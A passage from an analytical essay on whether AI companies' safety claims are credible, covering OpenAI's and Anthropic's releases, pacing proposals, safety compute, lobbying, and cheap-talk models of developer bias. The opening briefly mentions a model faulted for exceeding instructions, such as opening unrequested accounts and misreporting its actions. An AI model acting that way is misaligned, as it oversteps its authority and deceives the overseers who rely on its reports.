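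But few businesses would want a model with those faults. A bank that asks an agent to reconcile its accounts doesn't want it to open new ones or give a misleading report of what it did. OpenAI had just apologised to Australia for breaches of government websites, and another public failure would have been expensive. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have shelved the model too. A stronger test would be whether a company shelves a model that customers like and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

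The delay was also short, leaving OpenAI without a new top model for a month or two. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which outperformed GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on one test of agents at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI rates the new model Critical for hacking and says it is its first public model to rate High for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The filters reduce misuse, but they don't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which was the fault in GPT-6.1.

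### A request to slow down, and a release ten days later

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted every frontier developer to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. He also wanted developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement that would include China.

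Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that the request concerned models able to automate AI research completely. Anthropic expected developers to be able to train such models soon, and said current safeguards would not be enough for them.

Amodei's central sentence is about AI models in general and doesn't make that distinction. But he had not asked anyone to stop training or releasing models, so the launch didn't contradict his proposal, and the proposal cost Anthropic no sales in September. A company that promises to slow down for later models gives up nothing until it has such a model and has to decide whether to delay it.

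Amodei took some financial risk by publishing the essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Someone who wanted only a high offer price might have waited until after the listing. But he and Altman soon assured investors that pacing would not reduce investment, which helped share prices recover.

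Critics saw commercial advantages in the essay. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said the largest developers were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and partners.

A slowdown would protect the leading company if it limited how fast every company could improve its models, because those behind would stay behind. A ceiling on capability would instead let them catch up while the leader waited. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, which would favour the companies in front, including his own. But someone who feared only the speed of progress would propose the same thing.

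A developer would also risk little by requesting a slowdown that it expected governments to refuse. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, which committed none of them to a slower pace.

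The offer to admit evaluators is more valuable because Anthropic can carry it out alone. It is also a good costly signal, since a company with something to hide would lose more from inspection than one without. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest that outside reviewers will publish embarrassing results. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, so neither company gives the other an advantage by doing so. The offer's value depends heavily on who chooses the evaluators and sets their terms. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government centre that tests AI models, said the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards and were not asking for more oversight from the centre.

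Altman said in September that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". He gave safety as a reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026, though the company also had a commercial reason to wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He claimed that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. A list of dates and amounts would make Amodei's claim easier to assess.

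OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Its High rating for speeding up AI development doesn't mean that it can fully automate research, so OpenAI broke no promise by selling it. But it was the most advanced model yet of the kind Anthropic said should come more slowly, and anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could use it two months after Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself.

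### Computing power for safety

Developers also reveal their priorities in how they divide their resources. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. In its draft prospectus, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but didn't say how much it spends on it.

The 6% comes from a single week that Anthropic chose, and it depends on what the company counts as safety. The figure may understate the effort, because some safety research needs many people but little computing power. But Anthropic has argued that safety research depends on experiments with frontier models, which take a lot of computing power. If so, a 6% share is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety has the highest priority.

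OpenAI's higher figure of 20% for monitoring is a share of the computing power used by the work it monitors, not of the company's total. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add only 2% to the total. Monitoring also catches bad behaviour in existing models, whereas safety research aims to make later models behave better, so a company could do a lot of one and very little of the other.

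OpenAI's earlier promise is easier to compare with Anthropic's figure. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible, and the magazine Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. OpenAI got good publicity in 2023 and faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity a year later. Even an accurate percentage would show only how a company divides its resources on average. Its choice between the safety team and the product team when both want the next thousand chips would reveal more.

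### Promises to the White House

The 20% promise is a single case, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, 15 in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The researchers took 30 specific actions from the text of the promises, such as outside testing for dangerous abilities and rewards for people who report flaws. For each action, they gave a company 1 if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had taken the action, and 0 otherwise.

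OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 actions). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon followed, each with at least 60%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. xAI was not a signatory.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. The low scores might mean that companies favored the promises that were cheaper to keep, since good security is expensive and a report on a model's limitations is fairly cheap. But a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, and several of those that scored zero do little model development.

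A high score doesn't prove that a company sacrificed anything, either. Wang and colleagues note that the public can't tell whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have hired outside testers anyway, to find faults before its customers did. The scores are better evidence of openness than of sacrifice, though openness has some value of its own because it makes later statements easier to check.

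### Bills and elections

Developers can support regulation in general and still oppose a particular law that would cost them money. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability when their systems caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that the protection would cover cases where AI helped someone make or use biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its representative Cesar Fernandez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

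A company worth $1.5 trillion already escapes most of the cost of a $5 trillion disaster. A law shielding it from liability would also spare it the part a court could have made it pay, leaving it with even less financial reason to prevent the disaster. OpenAI could reply that lawsuits are a slow and unpredictable way to make AI safe, and that it would accept direct regulation instead, but the bill it supported would have left victims with less compensation.

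Anthropic opposed a bill that would have given it the same protection from liability and could have saved it money. That makes its position more convincing than a general call for accountability. But opposing an unpopular bill also brings good publicity, and liability gives Anthropic a competitive advantage if it expects to cause fewer disasters than its rivals.

Leaders of the two companies funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation and opposes different AI rules in each state. The network spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, including $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Brockman gave his own money,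 not OpenAI's, but he helps run the company, and the network opposes the kind of rules that OpenAI has publicly welcomed.

Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, including $15 million on behalf of Bores, who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network (Anthropic, 2026), and in July it announced another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence elections, but money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, the company said it made the second gift because "transparency alone is insufficient" when models improve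 so fast.

These sums are small for the donors. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.24% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Brockman's $25 million is less than 0.1% of his stake in OpenAI. The gifts show which laws the donors prefer, but not how much they would give up to get them. Anthropic's gifts are consistent with both concern for the public and an interest in rules that bind its rivals. Brockman may believe that differing state laws would slow useful technology without making it safer, or he may be protecting the value of his shares.

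The leaders of other developers are harder to judge by their spending. Meta set up its own political committee in September 2025 to support state candidates who favour AI development. Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, about four times as much as the two AI networks together, but he has so many other interests that the total is weak evidence of his views on AI rules.

In a CNBC poll, 52% of voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. This suggests that Public First was closer to voters' views than Leading the Future. Leading the Future's candidates still won 41 of 48 races, but many of them were in safe seats. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Backing likely winners is more useful for gaining access to lawmakers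 than for changing who gets elected.

### Disagreement inside the companies

Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees over the campaign against Bores. Some may have objected because they disliked the attacks on one candidate or the company's association with an unpopular cause, rather than because they feared a catastrophe. But they wanted different things from the law than Brockman, their company's president, did.

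A developer's founders, safety researchers, salespeople and investors may each prefer a different level of restraint, and its public statements reflect whoever had the most influence when it made them. Employees can also discourage carelessness by leaving, because a developer that loses its best researchers to a rival will struggle to keep up.

Amodei uses this pressure deliberately. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the staff a safety practice attracts can make it worth adopting, and other developers may copy it even if they care only about winning. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that applicants may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, in which case its rivals would be responding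 to a preference that few people have.

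## How large the bias is, and which way it points

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far a frontier developer's interests differ from the public's. In laboratory studies, the experimenters choose the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, for example, assigned their language models a bias between 0 and 0.12. Any estimate for a real developer has to start from assumptions, so it can only show how those assumptions combine and which matter most.

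### An estimate from assumed numbers

The member of the public and the chief executive from the earlier example can serve again, with a rival added. Every input is assumed.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| What everyone gains from a safe launch | 1 |
| What each person loses in a catastrophe | 99 |
| What the executive gains on top if his company is first | 9 |
| Chance that a rival launches if his company holds back | 90% |
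| How much more dangerous he thinks the rival's system is | 2 percentage points |

The first two values give the public a threshold of 1%, which the Australian survey weakly supports, but no evidence supports the 9.

With no rival, the executive's threshold is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9.2%. If a rival would launch anyway with 90% probability, holding back removes only a tenth of the danger, and his threshold becomes 10/(10 + 99 × 0.1), or about 50%. If he also believes the rival's system is two percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, holding back adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.02 × 99, or about 1.8. That raises his threshold to 11.8/19.9, or about 59%.

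These last two figures are slightly too high because they leave out the 1 that he, like everyone else, would gain if the rival's launch went well. Including it lowers them to 48% and 57%.

A threshold of 57% sounds monstrous, but it applies to a choice in which holding back prevents very little.

The rival can change the public's threshold too. If both systems are equally dangerous, the public doesn't care who launches, and its threshold stays at 1%. But if the rival's system really is two percentage points riskier, a public that knew this would let the safer company launch at risks of up to 19%. At 19%, launching is worth 0.81 − 0.19 × 99 = −18 to the public, and holding back is worth the same, 0.9 × (0.79 − 0.21 × 99) = −18.

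The executive and a fully informed public are 38 points apart if he is right about his rival, and 56 points apart if he is wrong and the two systems are equally dangerous.

### Which assumption matters most

Halving or doubling one input at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. The table also includes two larger changes. In each row, the public shares the executive's view of the rival.

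| Change | Executive's threshold | Public's threshold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 19% | 38 |
| Rival holds back 20% of the time instead of 10% | 37% | 9% | 28 |
| Rival holds back 50% of the time | 18% | 3% | 15 |
| Extra gain from being first is 4.5 instead of 9 | 44% | 19% | 25 |
| Loss in a catastrophe is 198 instead of 99 | 44% | 19% | 25 |
| Rival's system is one point more dangerous instead of two | 53% | 10% | 43 |
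| Rival's system is no more dangerous | 48% | 1% | 47 |

The executive's threshold depends most on whether the rival would hold back, which is very hard to know. The gap depends slightly more on the private value of winning and on how bad a catastrophe would be. A smaller safety lead lowers his threshold but widens the gap, because it weakens the public's reason to prefer his company.

Under a rule that binds every developer, the executive doesn't have to consider what a rival would do if his company stopped. If all the systems are equally dangerous and he has a one-in-four chance of winning, his average gain from letting the race go on is 1 + 9/4 = 3.25. He would then support a ban at any risk above 3.25/102.25, or 3.2%, while the public would want one at 1%. On these numbers, his threshold differs from the public's by about two percentage points for an industry-wide ban, compared with 47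 points for stopping his own company alone.

The private value of winning also differs between executives. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of a plan that Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented in 2017 for a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. This is only one person's recollection. Amodei, who had hired Hedley, wanted OpenAI to pursue cooperation, so an estimate of the company's bias in 2017 would have depended on whether Brockman or Amodei was taken to represent it.

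### Why the gap in percentages is not *b*

The bias *b* is a difference in restraint, but the thresholds are probabilities of catastrophe, so the gap of 8.2 percentage points between 1% and 9.2% doesn't mean that *b* is 0.082.

Converting these thresholds into desired levels of restraint requires a further assumption about how restraint should rise with danger. Suppose restraint is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete ban), and each side wants it to rise in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, reaching 0.5 at that side's threshold. If the chance is 0.2%, the public wants restraint of 0.1 and the executive wants 0.01, a gap of 0.09. At 2%, the public wants a complete ban and the executive wants restraint of 0.11, a gap of 0.89. Above 18.4%, both want a complete ban, so the gap disappears.

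The same pair of thresholds can therefore produce a bias anywhere from 0 to 0.89. The bias exceeds 0.25, the level at which a constant bias makes cheap talk uninformative, for any chance of catastrophe between about 0.6% and 14%.

### When a reassurance should change the public's decision

A simpler version of the model avoids this conversion by giving the public only two options, proceed or stop. The developer knows the chance of catastrophe, *p*. The public knows only that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, say 20%. The public's threshold is *s*, and the developer's is *d*, which is larger.

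The developer wants to proceed whenever *p* is below *d*, so that is when it says "proceed". A public that hears this learns only that *p* lies between 0 and *d*, which makes the average danger *d*/2. Its expected gain from proceeding falls in a straight line as *p* rises, so the average is all it needs to know. It should proceed if *d*/2 is below *s*, or in other words if

*d* < 2*s*.

A reassurance should therefore change the public's mind only if the developer's threshold is less than twice its own.

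If the public's threshold is 1%, a developer with a threshold of 1.5% passes. When the developer says "proceed", the danger averages 0.75%, and proceeding is worth 0.9925 − 0.0075 × 99 = 0.25 to the public. The public will sometimes proceed when the danger is 1.2% or 1.4%, which it would have refused had it known, but it still gets 75% of the benefit it would have got with perfect information.

The advice of a developer with a threshold of 9.2% doesn't change the public's decision. When the developer says "proceed", the danger averages 4.6%, and proceeding at that level is worth −3.6 to the public. The public should therefore stop, as it would have without advice, even in cases where the danger is only 0.1% and both sides would be better off going ahead.

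The developer could not do better by choosing its words more carefully. If it promised to say "very safe" only when the danger was below 1%, it would still want to proceed at a danger of 5%, and would say "very safe" then too. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves a general version of this. When the receiver has two options, either the sender does best by recommending whichever one it prefers, or nothing it says will help.

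In the example without a rival, a threshold of 2% corresponds to an extra gain from winning about equal to what the executive gains as an ordinary member of the public. He can reassure the public only if winning brings him no more than that. If a rival with an equally dangerous system is 90% likely to launch anyway, the limit falls to about a tenth of that. Under the industry-wide rule, the executive with a one-in-four chance of winning still fails, at 3.2%, but one with less than an 11% chance would pass. Companies that expect to lose the race may therefore give the most reliable advice about stopping it.

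Regulators can sometimes get more honest answers by asking a less precise question. In Grossman and Helpman's *Special Interest Politics* (2001), a lobbyist who knows which of two situations the government faces will report it truthfully if its bias is less than half the distance between them. Suppose everyone knows that the danger is either 0.3 or 0.7 on the restraint scale. A developer that wants 0.1 less restraint than the public will admit to 0.7, because a lie would lead to restraint of 0.3 when it wants 0.6. If the danger could be any number and the regulator asked for the exact figure, the regulator could not believe the same developer's answer.

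The public can also gather its own evidence. *Accept or Reject*, a study of decisions such as whether to approve a loan, finds that a decision-maker with private information does better by consulting a biased expert and then deciding alone than by handing the decision to the expert or requiring both to agree. For AI, this favours a regulator with its own testers over one that leaves the decision to developers.

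### The bias depends on what the statement is about

A company that announces its own model is ready has already decided that it wants to launch. It would say the same thing whether the system carried a 0.1% risk or a 9% risk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, gives this as a standard case in which talk conveys no information, because the sender wants the same action whatever the risk.

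*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same result for a model of conflict in which every sender wants the receiver to cooperate. It also shows that messages become partly informative again if they cost some senders even slightly more than others. A small fine for launch claims that later prove false might create such a difference, since a company with weak safeguards would be more likely to pay it.

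A developer's statements about its rivals have the opposite bias, so its warnings about them are weak evidence, but the public can take the developer seriously when it says that a competitor's product is fairly safe.

A developer can warn that AI in general is dangerous without naming a product or delaying a launch. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the labs have issued such warnings for years while their business has grown enormously. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Whether a developer has reason to overstate or understate the general danger depends on how it expects a government to respond and how that response would affect its rivals.

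Many announcements combine these claims, as Anthropic's did when it presented Fable 5 as dangerously good at hacking but safe with its safeguards. A company selling a capable product has reason to exaggerate both the product's skills and its safeguards. The public should not treat the company's candour about the skills as evidence that it is equally candid about the safeguards.

### Motives to exaggerate the danger

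By September 2026 many people suspected developers of overstating the danger of AI. The Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Experts and analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggested that the companies wanted to appeal to investors before going public, keep out smaller competitors and write their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

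Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, calls all such stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was debating how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. And some of the people who give the gravest warnings gave up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024.

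This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger. The survey is particularly useful because the public can use it to judge the general warning without relying on any company. But a warning can be sincere and still serve the speaker's interests, and we can learn much less from Alexander's evidence about why a company repeats it in a particular month or which rules it proposes in response. Even Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

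A rule that burdens rivals can reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose a testing rule would cost a large developer $2 billion and prevent a disaster that would cost it $100 billion. The developer would support the rule, and warn of the danger, whenever the chance of disaster was above 2%. If the rule also drove out small competitors and brought the developer $1 billion in new business, it would start to warn at 1%. If the new business was worth more than $2 billion, the developer would warn however small the danger was, so its warnings would not be evidence of danger.

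Now suppose the disaster would cost society $500 billion and the rule would cost society $4 billion. Society should want the rule at any risk above 0.8%. The developer with nothing to gain from its rivals' troubles warns too late, at 2%, because it bears only part of the harm. If it stood to gain $1.2 billion from those troubles, its two selfish motives would cancel out and it would warn at 0.8%, the same threshold as society's.

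A company that attracts customers or investors by sounding alarmed benefits whether or not any government acts on its warning. Because the warning itself brings a reward, it isn't cheap talk in the strict sense. If the reward is the same at every level of danger and nobody checks the claim, companies with harmless systems will sound alarmed too.

### When the public does not know the bias

So far we have assumed that the public knows the developer's threshold. Suppose instead that the threshold is either 1.5% or 9.2%, and the public can't tell which. A developer with the higher threshold says "proceed" about six times as often, and at much higher levels of danger. The public would need to be about 99% sure it was dealing with the cautious developer before acting on "proceed". A few untrustworthy developers can therefore lead the public to disregard a trustworthy one, which gives the trustworthy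 one good reason to want outsiders to verify its motives as well as its models.

Average exaggeration can also fall as the receiver becomes less certain of the sender's motive. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds this effect for senders who lose something by lying and whose eagerness to impress is partly hidden. A receiver in doubt responds less to the sender's claims, so the sender gains less by inflating them. But the receiver isn't necessarily better informed, since they can't tell how much of a strong claim comes from the facts and how much from an unusually eager sender.

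Even the direction of the bias may be hidden. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) considers senders who hold real evidence and can disclose it at a cost. Some want to raise the public's estimate and others want to lower it. In either case, a sender that is undecided about disclosing expects outside evidence to move the public's beliefs in its favour on average, which makes it more tempting to keep quiet and save the cost. If disclosure is expensive, a developer may therefore publish less when it expects independent evaluators to report anyway.

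Developers may also try to look unbiased. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) lists several models of advisers who care about looking unbiased, including one by Stephen Morris from 2001. Such a developer might describe a safe AI model as risky because reassurance would sound like a sales pitch, and the public would then not learn that the model is safe.

### Whether greater danger brings interests together

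In the two-option model, the developer and the public disagree only when the danger lies between their thresholds. Below 1% both want to proceed, and above 9.2% both want to stop. The rule that *d* must be less than 2*s* depends on treating every danger up to the maximum as equally likely, an assumption that puts many cases in the disputed range.

Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that the danger is 0.1%, a 10% chance that it is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. With no advice, the public faces an average danger of 5.6% and should stop. If the developer with a threshold of 9.2% says "proceed", the average falls to about 0.6%, and the public should go ahead. The advice is useful even though the developer's threshold is nine times the public's, because both would proceed at 0.1% and stop at 50%.

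*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) reaches a related conclusion for senders who commit to a test and then report what it found. Whether the senders' reports are informative depends more on how each side's payoffs change with the facts than on whether the two sides rank the options the same way in any one situation.

A rival can undo this agreement. The executive who expects a slightly more dangerous rival to launch anyway has a threshold of 57%, so he would say "proceed" even at 50%, and the public would again learn nothing. If an equally dangerous rival were certain to launch, he would want to launch at any risk below 100%, because a shared loss cancels out, as Tan found. Tan also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

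*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for two companies that can race or pace themselves. In a made-up example, a company racing at full speed increases its profits by 40% a year, a racing rival takes 20 points off that growth, and pacing means going at half speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both pace. If racing adds a yearly risk of disaster below 10%, no agreement to pace can last, because both companies would rather race. Once the added risk reaches 20%, neither would gain by secretly speeding up, even if the other never found out. Between 10% and 20%, whether an agreement lasts depends on how quickly each company can detect cheating, and an evaluator such as METR working inside the companies could speed up detection.

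But racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a company that expects its rival to race has no reason to slow down alone. Greater danger gives developers a stronger common interest in stopping, but they still have to trust each other to stop. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter (*Import AI 468*, 2026), a similar paper, *Racing to Ruin*, concludes that rivals can sustain a slowdown if they can see some of each other's progress and regard each other as trustworthy and rational.

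### Warnings that rivals do not believe

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a frightened rival may slow down, and the rival knows this.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the rival thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger and would start the safety project if it thought the chance was above 50%. An honest lab would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger was real and 5% of the time if it wasn't, so its warning should raise the rival's estimate to 67%. But if the rival suspects that the lab, hoping to slow it down, would also give a warning half the time when there was no danger, the same warning should raise the estimate only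 to 17%, and the rival won't start the project.

The paper finds that labs can get stuck in what it calls a hysteresis trap. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it keeps its risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust by disclosing only some test results to make a warning look more severe. If a lab shows its rival only the two tests its model failed, the rival can't tell whether the model failed two out of two or two out of fifty.

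According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, because the rival would soon discover a bluff. But a rival that close is often also the one best placed to overtake a lab that stops to deal with the danger. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could check the warning without that conflict of interest, provided both labs trusted it and neither had chosen it alone.
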